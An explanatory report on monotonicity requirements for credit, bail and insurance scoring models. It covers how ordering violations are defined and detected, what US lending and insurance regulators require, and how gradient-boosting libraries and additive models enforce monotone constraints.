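# Monotonicity in high-stakes AI decisions: requirements, methods and audits

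## What a monotone ordering is and when a decision violates it

Banks, courts, hospitals and insurers use statistical models to score people: how likely a borrower is to default, how likely a defendant is to offend again, how urgently a patient needs treatment. The model works from recorded facts about the person, which the field calls features. For many features nobody can say in advance how they should affect the score, but for some of them people are confident at least of the direction. More missed payments should not make a borrower look safer. A monotone ordering turns that kind of confidence into a rule: when one case is at least as high as another on certain named features, and the two are equal in every other respect, its output must not be lower. (For a score that ought to fall as the features rise, its output must not be higher.)

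A model violates monotonicity if it advises against bail for a defendant, then advises release when one more crime is added to the record and nothing else changes. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) got answers like this from GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. An observer can see that something is wrong with the pair of answers without knowing whether the defendant should be released.

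### Dominance

Take a lender's model f, which turns an applicant's features x into an estimated probability of default f(x). The lender is sure of the direction of two features, the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments as a share of income) and the number of missed payments. These are the ordered features. Write x ≤ x′ when x′ is at least as high as x on both of them and equal to x on all the rest. The model is monotone if, for every such pair,

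x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

When x′ is also strictly higher on at least one ordered feature, x′ dominates x. A feature that should lower the risk, such as income, enters with its sign reversed. An ordering violation is a pair in which one case dominates the other but gets a lower risk score, and the specific pair of inputs that shows it is a counterexample. Ties are allowed, so a model that gives everybody the same score is monotone, even though it is useless for telling cases apart.

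Suppose applicant A has a debt-to-income ratio of 30% and no missed payments, B has 30% and two missed payments, and C has 45% and none. They match on everything else. B and C both dominate A, but they are not comparable with each other, since B is worse on missed payments and C is worse on debt. If the model gives A a risk of 0.08 and B a risk of 0.06, it violates the ordering. The model can rank B and C either way without a violation, because the ordering doesn't specify how to weigh missed payments against debt.

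A relation that ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked is a partial order. Tao (2025), in *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations*, measures how much the order leaves unranked by the size of the largest set of cases in which no case dominates another. That size is one with a single feature, but with two features it can be anything from one to the size of the whole dataset. Cano, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2018), in *Monotonic classification*, note that real problems usually have orderings for only some of the features. This leaves even fewer comparable pairs, because two real applicants seldom match exactly on the unordered features. So a test often needs an edited copy of a real case, like the defendant with one crime added.

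Tao also explains why a violation is hard to defend. The example is software that decides whether two online advertisements describe the same product, but the same reasoning applies to lending. If A asks why B got the better score, the lender can't cite the ordered features, because B is at least as bad on every one, or the other features, because A and B are equal on them.

*Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) defines a "weak" monotonicity, which requires all else to be equal, and a "strong" one, which drops that condition. Under the strong version, a higher value of the feature must never come with a lower output, however the other features change. This is close to unusable for a lender. If the feature is income, two applicants with the same income each count as at least as high as the other, so their outputs must be equal and the model depends on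 income alone. In most of the literature, monotonicity means the weak version.

A model can violate monotonicity even when its training data does not. Sharma and Wehrheim give a toy example with five past loans, in which a higher income or a longer current contract never goes with a smaller loan, all else equal. A decision tree (a model made of yes-or-no splits) reproduces all five correctly. Yet for an applicant with an income of 30,000 dollars and no children, it predicts a "high" loan at a contract length of 9 and a "medium" one at 10. To rule this out, a developer has to impose a monotonicity constraint, a restriction in training or design that lets the output move in only one direction as a feature rises.

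### Averages can hide violations

An individual curve plots the model's output for one person as a single feature varies and the others stay fixed. Partial dependence is the average of these curves over a population. It is easy to chart, with one line per feature, but it is a poor test of monotonicity because the average can rise while some individual curves fall. Suppose one more missed payment raises the predicted risk from 0.1 to 0.4 for half of a lender's applicants and lowers it from 0.3 to 0.2 for the other half. The average rises from 0.2 to 0.3, as it should, which hides the violation for the second half.

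Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, built a simulation in which averaging almost completely hides a feature's effect. The outcome rose with the feature at a slope of 5 for about half the cases and fell at the same slope for the rest, depending on the sign of another variable. They fitted a boosted-tree model (many small decision trees added together) to 1,000 simulated cases. The partial dependence was nearly flat, but the curves for individual cases split into rising and falling groups. Boston house prices showed a milder version of this. On average, the predicted price hardly changed with the age of the homes in a district, but it rose with age in some districts and fell in others.

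Averages over groups can also hide ordering violations. Wang and Gupta (2020) prove in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* that a model can give two groups equal average scores and still contain violations of any size. In their example, an agency required to fund poorer schools at least as often as richer ones nationwide can meet that target and still favour richer schools in some states.

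Individual curves settle the question in principle, but only if there is one for every possible combination of the other features. Any dominating pair can be linked by steps that raise one ordered feature at a time, such as from A to C and then from C to somebody with 45% and two missed payments. If the output never falls on any step, it cannot be lower at the end than at the start. A chart drawn for the people in a dataset covers only the combinations those people have.

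### Scores and decisions

Lenders and courts mostly act on a decision rather than on the score behind it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes the model's probability estimate from the decision, which comes from comparing that estimate with a threshold.

In the earlier example, A scores 0.08 and B scores 0.06. If the lender refuses everyone above 0.10, both get their loans and the violation affects only the scores. If the lender refuses everyone above 0.07, it turns down A but approves B, who has two missed payments. A violation in the scores becomes a violation in the decisions only when the threshold falls between the two scores. An audit of approvals and refusals alone will therefore tend to find fewer violations than an audit of the scores, for the same model and the same pairs. The violations it misses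 can still matter, because a lender may later move the threshold or use the score to set an interest rate. A monotone score with one fixed threshold always gives monotone decisions.

### Comparing two features

One borrower has a single payment 60 days late and another has a single payment 90 days late. If 60-day and 90-day late payments are counted separately, each borrower is higher on one count, so neither dominates, although almost everyone would consider the 90-day record worse. Pairwise monotonicity covers such cases with a rule comparing two features, for example that a 90-day late payment must raise risk at least as much as a 60-day one. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Dangxing Chen and Weicheng Ye, 2022) states the rule for credit scores as a requirement that, for the same number of overdue payments, paying later must have a worse effect on the score.

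A year later Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, split the rule into two strengths. Let u be the count of the more serious item and v the count of the less serious one. With everything else equal, the rule requires

f(u, v + c) ≤ f(u + c, v) for every c > 0.

The strong form requires this at all values of u and v, and the weak form only where u = v. The strong form applies to felonies and misdemeanours, so another felony must weigh at least as much as another misdemeanour, whatever is already on the record. The weak form applies to recent and old late payments, because the effect of one more late payment depends on how many there are already, and a comparison from unequal counts would mix the effect of recency with the effect of count. The distinction is not strict, since Chen and Ye find that the effect of each further felony also shrinks, but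 they still impose the strong form for reasons of justice rather than statistics.

If a credit score violates monotonicity by penalizing a shorter payment delay more than a longer one, a borrower who is already late can improve the score by waiting another month. *Shapley in Context* (2026) extends monotonicity to explanations of a score, requiring that a feature that consistently moves the output more also receive the larger share of the credit or blame.

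### Grounds for an ordering

Somebody has to choose which features get an ordering, and the choice can rest on quite different things.

A monotone ordering occasionally follows from logic, though few orderings in lending or bail are that certain. Fluri and colleagues give two examples in which the true answers must be in order however events turn out. A football team cannot win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 tournament had to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group. The men's 100-metre record cannot get slower, so the time forecast for a later year must not be longer than the time forecast for an earlier one.

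Most orderings in credit rest on an empirical claim that the outcome rises with the feature, and data can count against that claim. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built two credit scorecards (tables that award points for each answer) from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers and expected default to fall as income rose. In an initial split of the data, 8.80% of the lowest income band defaulted and 9.12% of the next band up, after which the rate fell steadily to 4.38% at the top. The reversal in the lowest two bands is weak evidence against the ordering, because with about 14,000 people in each band it is smaller than one standard error, and it disappears when the band edges move. Freiesleben and colleagues question the ordering for exceptionally high incomes, which may go with volatile self-employment or irregular cash flow. They offer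 no figures, and the scorecard data cannot test the idea because the top band pools everybody earning 9,900 a month or more.

A normative ground is a view about how to treat people. Wang and Gupta, who argue from duties to individuals, state one such norm as "do not penalize good attributes." They trained a small neural network on 19,064 records to predict who would pass the bar exam, using test scores and grades. Among applicants who scored 15 on the admission test, on the dataset's scale, the network rated those with a grade average of 2.7 more likely to pass than those with 3.5.

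Overfitting in a sparse part of the data could explain that result, but Wang and Gupta point out that clean data could produce it too. They imagine a large university that gives every student a 2.7. If its students were strong, a 2.7 would be a good sign, and a model that learned this would be accurate but would still penalise some applicants for better grades. In that case the empirical ground for monotonicity fails, while the normative ground still holds. Fluri and colleagues met the same problem when they worded their bail test. Earlier studies asked whether the defendant would reoffend within two years, but Fluri and colleagues asked whether the defendant should get bail. They chose this wording because releasing someone on account of a worse record is plainly unfair, whereas they think it conceivable, though unlikely, that beyond some number of crimes one more lowers the true chance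 of reoffending.

Missed payments are among the clearest cases in lending. One of Poretschkin's scorecards gives 8 points for no payments 30 to 59 days late, −13 for one and −28 for two or more. Since 20 points double the odds of repayment, going from 8 to −28 cuts those odds by a factor of about 3.5. Few people would think it unfair to count a missed payment against a borrower. With age, both the direction of the effect and the fairness of using it are doubtful. Older borrowers might be safer because they have had time to save, or riskier because retirement cuts their income. Even a lender who was sure of the direction would have to defend marking people down for something they cannot change. Poretschkin left age out of both scorecards on fairness grounds. The number of open loans falls between these two cases. More loans should mean more risk, but the scorecards exempt zero from the rule,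 as is common in credit scoring, because someone with no loans may have little repayment history.

### What a violation proves

Most tests of a model compare its outputs with the right answers. In bail and lending, the right answer is often unknown. When a defendant stays in jail, for example, we can't observe whether release would have led to another crime. An ordering check can still be used because it requires knowing only how the right answers for two cases compare, not what either answer is.

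Let p(A) and p(B) be the two applicants' true default risks, which nobody knows. If the ordering is correct, p(A) ≤ p(B). The model estimated 0.08 for A and 0.06 for B, which reverses that order, so at least one estimate is wrong. The two errors must add up to at least 0.02, so at least one estimate is off by 0.01 or more. If the ordering rests on a norm, there may be no true value to estimate, but at least one of the two decisions still has to change for the pair to satisfy the norm.

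A violation is an error only if the ordering is correct. If default risk rises again among very high earners, a model that appears to violate the ordering there may be right. Fluri and colleagues therefore prefer rules that always hold, accepting that they will find fewer faults so that each one is real. They also note that language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so some violations come from randomness alone. One counterexample proves that a model is not monotone, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is. Ruling violations out requires a certificate, which is a proof that a given trained model has none anywhere in a stated region of inputs.

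Even a genuine violation does not show which output is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a conflict with a correct monotonicity rule shows only that the model is inaccurate somewhere near the person's case, which is not enough to overturn the decision. Suppose A is refused a loan at a risk threshold of 0.07 and appeals, citing the file of B, who was approved. If the true risks are 0.08 for A and 0.12 for B, the lender was right by its own standard to refuse A and wrong to approve B.

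## What law and regulators require

The firms that build lending and insurance models choose most of the orderings in them. US law fixes a direction in only a few cases, such as the treatment of older credit applicants. In other cases it requires firms to explain a refusal or justify a price, and supervisors expect banks to examine the assumptions behind their models. Firms infer from these duties that a score should move in the expected direction, because they would struggle to explain or defend one that did not.

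### Orderings written into rules

The sentencing table that US federal judges consult is monotone by design. Its rows are levels of offence seriousness, its columns are categories of criminal history, and each cell gives a range of months in prison. Moving to a more serious offence or a heavier record, with the other unchanged, never lowers the range, although some neighbouring cells are equal. The Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines, which contain the table, advisory in 2005, so judges can sentence outside the range and actual sentences may not follow the table's order. The table also doesn't constrain software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

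In US credit law the clearest case is age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues Regulation B under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender with a statistically sound scoring system may use age to predict default, but must not give an elderly applicant's age "a negative factor or value." The official commentary applies this to scorecards. Applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many points for age as the most favoured group of younger applicants. If s(a) is the number of points for age a, the rule is

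s(a) ≥ s(b) whenever a ≥ 62 and b < 62.

This requirement applies in one direction only, but it is weaker than monotonicity in age because it sets no order among younger applicants or among older ones. A lender could give 10 points to applicants in their twenties, 25 to those in their thirties and 15 to those aged 40 to 61, as long as everyone aged 62 or over got at least 25. This scorecard would satisfy the commentary, although it is not monotone in age because the points fall at 40.

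Because the rule is based on a norm rather than on default rates, a lender could not give older applicants fewer points for age than younger ones, even if its own records showed more defaults after 62. The lender could leave age out or, as the regulation allows, use it only to favour older applicants.

The legal test also differs from an ordering check on pairs of applicants. Some lenders use one scorecard for people in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else. The CFPB does not treat such a system as scoring age, because the second card covers a wide range of ages that includes the elderly. Suppose a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old have files that are identical except for age, and the younger applicant's card awards more points. An auditor who changed only the age in the 25-year-old's file to 65 would see the score fall. The rule appears to forbid this drop but does not apply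 to it. It would apply if the lender put elderly applicants on a narrower card of their own.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 but kept the age rule. The amendment, published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, removed the "effects test", under which a practice that looked neutral could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. This matters for scoring models that use a feature that partly stands in for age, such as years in the current job. On the CFPB's reading, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) now covers such a feature only if somebody designed or applied it intending to favour or harm a protected group. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not accept that reading.

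Regulation B sets no comparable ordering for the features that lenders most want to constrain. A lender may not penalize applicants because their only earned income comes from a part-time job, but it "need not consider income at all." The rules on evaluating applications do not require a missed payment to lower a score. A lender whose model rewarded missed payments would run into trouble when it had to explain a refusal to the applicant.

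### Reasons for a refusal

A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. This duty dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, citing internal policies or telling applicants that their score was too low is not enough. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored and must include every factor that was a principal reason. It also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

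*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) interprets these provisions as requiring explanations that are faithful to the model. This is partly to discourage discrimination. If a lender could give any plausible reason, it could cite a short credit history when the real reason was the applicant's sex.

When a score violates an ordering, a reason that accurately reflects the model can be absurd. In the previous section's example, the lender refused applicant A, who had no missed payments, and approved applicant B, who had two. A common way to find the reasons for a refusal is to compare the applicant with an approved one and divide the difference in their scores among the features. A and B differ only in missed payments, so that feature accounts for the whole difference. The lender would have to tell A that the reason was missed payments, which implies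 that A would have been approved after missing two.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, work out this kind of comparison in detail. All of them worked in model risk at the bank Wells Fargo. Let d be the refused applicant, r the approved applicant used as a reference, and f the model's output, usually the log-odds of default. With two features, the share of the difference that belongs to feature 1 is

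E₁ = ½ { [f(d₁, d₂) − f(r₁, d₂)] + [f(d₁, r₂) − f(r₁, r₂)] }.

The first bracket is the effect of changing feature 1 while feature 2 stays at the refused applicant's value. The second is the effect of the same change with feature 2 at the reference applicant's value. The method averages the two. With more features, it takes a weighted average over more such comparisons.

If the refused applicant is worse on feature 1 and the model is monotone in it, neither bracket can be negative, so the feature's share is zero or counts against the applicant. It can be zero only if the feature made no difference in either comparison. Without monotonicity, the brackets can cancel. For example, if extra missed payments raise f by 0.4 at the refused applicant's level of debt and lower it by 0.4 at the reference applicant's level, the share is zero. Missed payments are then left off the list of reasons even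 though the model depends on them heavily.

Nair and colleagues tried the method on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features. The model was a neural network, constrained to be monotone in the six features that credit experts expected to have a monotone effect on default. One refused applicant had a predicted risk of 0.858, against 0.016 for the reference, mainly because of overdue accounts and a short credit history. Total debt was not constrained. The applicant owed almost two standard deviations more than the reference, yet total debt made up −3.4% of the difference in predicted risk, so it counted slightly in the applicant's favour. The effect was too small to matter to the decision, but if a refused applicant owed less than the reference, the same pattern could make low debt a reason for refusal.

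Nair and colleagues conclude that monotonicity on the relevant features "should be a general requirement" for credit models, because a model without it will not give reasonable explanations. This is a proposed standard, and they describe the existing rules as requiring only that explanations be clear and well supported.

The CFPB's commentary also counts against reading monotonicity into Regulation B. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant." The notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the applicant had lived there too briefly. The lender must give the true reason, for example "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The commentary lets lenders choose the reasons in several ways, including by finding the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below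 the average for people who only just passed. This method works even if the points rise and fall erratically. So the lender in the example could probably meet the wording of the rule by sending A a notice that lists "missed payments", even though this accurate description of the model would not help A.

The argument from explanations therefore says more about what applicants need than about what the regulation requires. Applicants whose notice names a factor without a direction will normally assume the usual one. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that this can mislead them if the model has no monotonicity constraint. An applicant who moves in the suggested direction may end up worse off before reaching the target, or may overshoot it, since people can rarely control things like their credit balances exactly. If the model is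 monotone in the feature, any movement in the right direction is safe, provided nothing else in the file changes.

Advice on what to change is safe only for the version of the model it was based on. Lenders retrain their models when the economy or borrowers' behaviour changes, and some scholars have proposed that lenders should have to honour their explanations of what to change. Monotonicity gives the applicant less protection than that. If the new version is also monotone in the feature, someone who paid off a debt will do at least as well under it as they would have done without paying, all else equal. They could still be refused, because the new version may be harsher overall. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), a study of credit-risk scoring on synthetic data, describes the constraint as "generally protective" of borrowers but warns that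 it doesn't make a score fair across groups.

The CFPB issued a circular in 2022 on adverse action notices (the letters that give applicants the reasons) for decisions based on complex algorithms, and another in 2023 on the proper use of its sample forms for these notices. It withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice that describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final (Federal Register, 2025). The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants accurate and specific reasons, however complex the model.

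Firms can also infer more from the duty than the law requires. Nair and colleagues argue that a credit model should be continuous as well as monotone, because a model that jumps can give two nearly identical applicants very different risk estimates. They think nobody could justify that to the applicant who is refused. By this reasoning, ordinary scorecards would fail too, because they put continuous features into bands. Yet the CFPB's own commentary describes how a lender may assign points to age bands, so the regulation clearly allows jumps, even if a bank's model reviewers object to them.

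### Model reviews at banks

Banks also have to satisfy their supervisors that they manage the risk of relying on models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on this, known as SR 11-7, with SR 26-2.

SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not mention monotonicity. The closest concept in it is "conceptual soundness", which is part of model validation. Reviewers check this by assessing and documenting the model's design, including the main assumptions, judgements and choice of data, as well as how developers built and tested it. For some models, the guidance suggests that measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical than assessing the theory.

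If a bank's model developer writes down the assumption that risk rises with missed payments, a reviewer may then find applicants whose predicted risk falls when they miss another payment. The developer then has to explain whether the assumption or the model is wrong. A monotonicity constraint prevents such reversals before the review starts, which gives the bank a reason to use one. The developer could also leave the model as it is and argue, with supporting data, that the reversal is real. SR 26-2 does not rule this out.

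In practice the constraint may be close to compulsory. Chen and Ye wrote in 2023, when SR 11-7 was still in force, that without monotonicity "even the most accurate ML model will not be accepted." If banks did review credit models this way, their standard was stricter than anything in the current guidance. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) makes the more modest case that the constraint is one way to make a credit model easier to interpret at a time when regulators worry about interpretability and validation. It also notes that popular software for boosted trees already supports the constraint, so a bank can adopt it without building anything new.

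SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for not following it. A footnote adds that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. Unexplained reversals in a credit model would therefore not justify supervisory criticism on their own, but the supervisor could act if they led to inaccurate refusal notices or serious losses.

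The regulators expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. They excluded generative and agentic AI because they consider both new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers a boosted-tree credit score but not a language model that recommends which applicants to refuse. The bank must decide what controls to put on that model. The gap matters because Fluri and colleagues found monotonicity violations in a language model's bail decisions.

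The OCC announced the change in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The regulators said they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### Insurance rates

Insurance regulators come closer to requiring that a prediction move in a particular direction as a feature changes. US states regulate insurance rates, and their laws typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of state regulators, publishes advice for officials who review the models used to price car and home insurance. Its main document, *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), was written for generalized linear models, which add up weighted features and convert the total into a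 prediction, such as the expected cost of claims.

Under item B.3.d of that white paper, the reviewer is to obtain a rational explanation of "why an increase in each predictor variable should increase or decrease" losses, or whatever else the model predicts. The wording assumes that increasing a feature always moves the prediction in the same direction. That is reasonable for a generalized linear model in which each feature enters once, because a single weight can move the prediction only one way.

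Tree-based models carry no such guarantee, and the matching item in the NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) is worded differently. It tells the reviewer to obtain at least one plot for every feature and a "rational explanation" for the relationship shown. An insurer can therefore file a curve that falls and then rises if it can explain the shape. For driver age it probably could, since both very young and very old drivers have more accidents. The NAIC also gives the item more importance for trees. It is Level 1, which the reviewer needs to begin the review, whereas for generalized linear models it is Level 3, which a reviewer usually requests only when earlier answers have left concerns unresolved.

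Of the items in both documents, C.2.a comes closest to a monotone ordering. Under it, the insurer explains how each feature relates to the risk of loss, and the model's results should match the expected direction. For tree-based models, the plots should match that direction.

The NAIC suggests partial dependence plots, along with two alternatives, but the averages in a partial dependence plot can hide ordering violations. An insurer could file a full set of plots that all slope the right way, even if the model has many violations. The appendix warns reviewers that these plots treat features as independent of one another, but that is a separate problem from averaging.

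Item C.9.d of the same appendix, also Level 1, makes a much stricter check possible. Under this item, the insurer documents the model fully enough for someone to reproduce the rate for any theoretical customer. It can provide diagrams of all the trees, a list of if-then rules, or a table of every possible combination of characteristics and its prediction. A reviewer with that table could find every violation by comparing each pair in which one customer dominates the other. The table would be enormous for a model with many features, and the appendix has no instruction to make this comparison, but the filing may already contain the documents needed for a certificate or a counterexample.

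The white paper on generalized linear models also includes a check that could catch a model that is monotone in the wrong direction. Under item C.6.b, the reviewer compares a characteristic's effect in the model with its effect in the state's raw claims data. In the NAIC's example, customers with some characteristic cost 0.7 times as much as others in the raw data, but the model gives them a factor of 1.25. Customers whose raw claims costs are 30% lower would then pay 25% more, all else equal. This can be correct if those customers also differ from the others in some way that lowers their claims and that the model counts separately, though the reviewer may still want to know what that difference is. An ordering check would not catch this problem, because a model that applied the factor of 1.25 to everybody with the characteristic would be consistent.

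The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), an insurance trade group, argues that the demand for explanations imposes a test of causation or intuition with no basis in law. The regulators' answer, in item B.3.d, is that possible causes may be relevant but proving causation is "neither practical nor expected."

This answers only part of the objection. An insurer doesn't have to prove that a feature causes losses, but for generalized linear models the explanation "should go beyond demonstrating correlation", and in both documents a feature without a rational explanation may face closer scrutiny. The white paper's summary of best practice is less demanding. Reviewers only have to determine whether a characteristic is related to differences in expected losses or expenses. A feature could pass that test on the data alone and still draw questions because nobody can explain why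 it works. Lenders have more freedom. In its "age of automobile" example, the CFPB accepts that a factor can predict default for reasons the applicant cannot see.

NAMIC's worry about legal force is easier to answer. The white paper states that it is not intended to change the legal standards for approving rates and could not do so, and that each state decides how to use it. An insurance department that rejected a model only because one of its curves sloped in the wrong direction would need authority under state law, most likely the ban on unfairly discriminatory rates.

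## Constraining tree and additive models

Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, fitting each new tree to the errors the earlier ones leave. An applicant lands in one leaf of each tree, and the applicant's score is the sum of the numbers assigned to those leaves.

Suppose a lender wants the risk score to rise with missed payments. As a tree grows, the software splits its leaves in two, for example into applicants with fewer than two missed payments and applicants with two or more. If the leaf for fewer missed payments would get the higher value, the software rejects the split and looks for another.

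Checking each split separately is not enough, because both new leaves may split again. Suppose the first split gives 0.2 for fewer than two missed payments and 0.6 for two or more, which is the right order. Each side then splits on income, which is unconstrained. On the lower side, low earners get 0.5 and everyone else gets 0.1. On the upper side, low earners get 0.35 and everyone else gets 0.7. Every split passes the check, but a low earner's score drops from 0.5 to 0.35 with the second missed payment.

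To prevent this, the software uses the midpoint of the first two leaves, 0.4, as a bound. Later leaves on the lower side can't go above 0.4, and later leaves on the upper side can't go below it. The low earners' 0.5 falls to 0.4 and their 0.35 rises to 0.4, so in this tree the second missed payment makes no difference to low earners.

These bounds make the whole tree monotone. Two applicants who differ only in missed payments follow the same path until a split on missed payments separates them. After that, the applicant with fewer missed payments can only reach leaves with values at or below the midpoint, and the other only leaves with values at or above it.

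A sum of monotone trees is monotone too. If x′ dominates x, then every tree T satisfies T(x) ≤ T(x′), and adding up these inequalities gives

T₁(x) + … + Tₙ(x) ≤ T₁(x′) + … + Tₙ(x′).

A default model then converts the total into a probability with an increasing function, which keeps the order, so the model is monotone by construction on the constrained features. The method is stricter than necessary, because the total would still rise if one tree dropped slightly and another rose by more at the same point.

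### Looser bounds

The midpoint is also stricter than necessary within a single tree. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) shows this for LightGBM, a popular boosting library. In the paper's example, the output must rise from left to right, and the first split gives 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right. The right side then splits into a top leaf of 0.5 and a bottom leaf of 0.8. A group of cases at the bottom left has a true value of 0.7.

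LightGBM's midpoint method caps that group at 0.45. A looser method caps it at the lowest leaf value on the right, 0.5. The loosest method compares cases at the bottom left only with the leaf directly to their right, so the cap is 0.8 and the group gets its true value of 0.7.

The gain in practice was small. Auguste and colleagues predicted which of 48,842 people in US census data earned more than $50,000, with constraints on age, education and working hours. Their best method cut the prediction error by up to 1% early in training but by only about 0.1% at its best point, This is probably because later trees can make up for much of what a cap removes from an earlier one.

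Part of that gain came from delaying splits on constrained features, because an early split on one puts bounds on most of the tree. The method multiplies the apparent benefit of such a split by a factor that grows with depth. With a setting of 2, the factor is zero on the first two levels, 0.5 on the third and 0.75 on the fourth.

LightGBM now offers both looser methods, but according to LightGBM's *Parameters*, the default is still "basic", which "over-constrains the predictions". A developer who sets only the direction of each feature therefore gets the strictest of the three methods.

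### Differences between the libraries

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* describes XGBoost and LightGBM as enforcing monotonicity in much the same way, by restricting splits and bounding leaf values. CatBoost builds symmetric trees, which use the same split across a whole level, and adjusts the leaf values in each round.

The paper attributes CatBoost's adjustment to "model shrinkage", but that can't be the whole explanation. CatBoost's documentation defines shrinkage as multiplying the model by a coefficient above 0 and no higher than 1, which preserves the order of predictions and so cannot correct a reversed one. The documentation also says that constraints are available only when training on CPUs, so a bank that trains on GPUs would have to switch to CPUs to use them.

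XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* warns that a constraint can also make a tree stop growing early with the library's faster training methods. These methods group a feature's values into bins and consider splits only between bins, and the constraint may rule out all of those splits. The document suggests using more bins.

Since version 3.4.0, XGBoost has also supported monotonicity constraints on trees that predict several outcomes at once, such as default within one year and within two. If a split would violate the constraint for one outcome, XGBoost gives both sides the same value for that outcome, but the split can still separate applicants on the others.

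### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only features with a numerical order. LightGBM and CatBoost accept constraints only on numerical features, so a lender that stores payment history as the labels "never late", "late once" and "often late" has to recode them as 0, 1 and 2 before it can constrain the feature.

A missing value is neither higher nor lower than any number, so it also falls outside the ordering. According to LightGBM's *Advanced Topics*, the library handles missing values separately by default. A constrained model may therefore give applicants with no recorded payment history a better score than applicants with a clean one. An optional setting treats zeros as missing, which could take people with zero missed payments out of the ordering.

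LightGBM's option to fit a sloping line in each leaf, instead of a single number, removes the guarantee even for numerical features. In that mode, LightGBM applies the constraints when it chooses splits but not when it fits the lines. Within a leaf, the output can therefore decrease as missed payments rise, even though the developer has set the constraint correctly.

H2O, another modelling platform, supports monotonicity constraints only for certain outcome distributions. The list on its documentation page *monotone_constraints* omits the Poisson and gamma distributions, which insurers often use to model the number and size of claims.

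The developer also has to set the constraint in the right direction. In a tutorial for the software company SAS, Austin Cook wanted predicted default risk to increase with debt, but he had to specify a decreasing constraint because the software was modelling the probability of the first outcome code, 0, which stood for a good loan. An increasing constraint would also have produced a monotone model, but in the wrong direction.

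### Additive models

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

An additive model is monotone in a feature if that feature's curve is monotone, because the other features don't change the curve's shape. Even a partial dependence plot, which averages the curves for individual people, shows conclusively whether the model is monotone in it, because those curves all have the same shape.

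Explainable Boosting Machines, from Microsoft's InterpretML project, are additive models that build their curves from boosted trees. A developer can constrain a curve to be monotonic during training or correct it afterwards with isotonic regression, which averages neighbouring values that are in the wrong order. For example, values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, with equal numbers of people at each, would become 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5.

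InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation generally recommends enforcing monotonicity after training, because a model constrained during training can get round the constraint through a correlated feature. In *Monotone models*, an online discussion among the project's developers and users, Rich Caruana gives the extreme case of data with two copies of a feature. If the developer constrains only one copy, the model can use the other to undo the constraint.

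Suppose a lender's model uses two nearly identical counts of missed payments, one from its own records and one from a credit bureau. If only one is constrained, its curve would rise and the other might fall. The model would be monotone in the constrained count, all else equal, but a real missed payment raises both counts, and the score could still go down. Making one curve monotone after training doesn't remove this conflict, but the developer can see the unconstrained pattern first and notice that something is wrong. Caruana accepts that constraints during training are better when every feature needs to be monotone.

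Straightening a feature's curve does not guarantee that an Explainable Boosting Machine is monotone in that feature. By default, the model also includes terms for pairs of features, nine of them in a model with ten features, and the straightening function does not change them. To make the whole model monotone in a feature, InterpretML advises leaving out every pair term that contains it.

### Penalties during training

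Neural additive models use a small neural network for each curve. Chen and Ye's *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* constrains them by adding two penalties to the usual measure of prediction error:

error + λ Σ max(0, −f′ᵢ(x))² + η Σ max(0, f′ᵥ(x) − f′ᵤ(x))².

The first sum covers every feature i that should raise the risk, at evenly spaced values x. Its terms are zero where the feature's curve rises and positive where it falls. The second sum imposes weak pairwise monotonicity. It penalizes any value at which v's curve is steeper than u's, where u is again the more serious item of each pair. Training starts with λ and η at zero and repeats with larger values until the penalties vanish.

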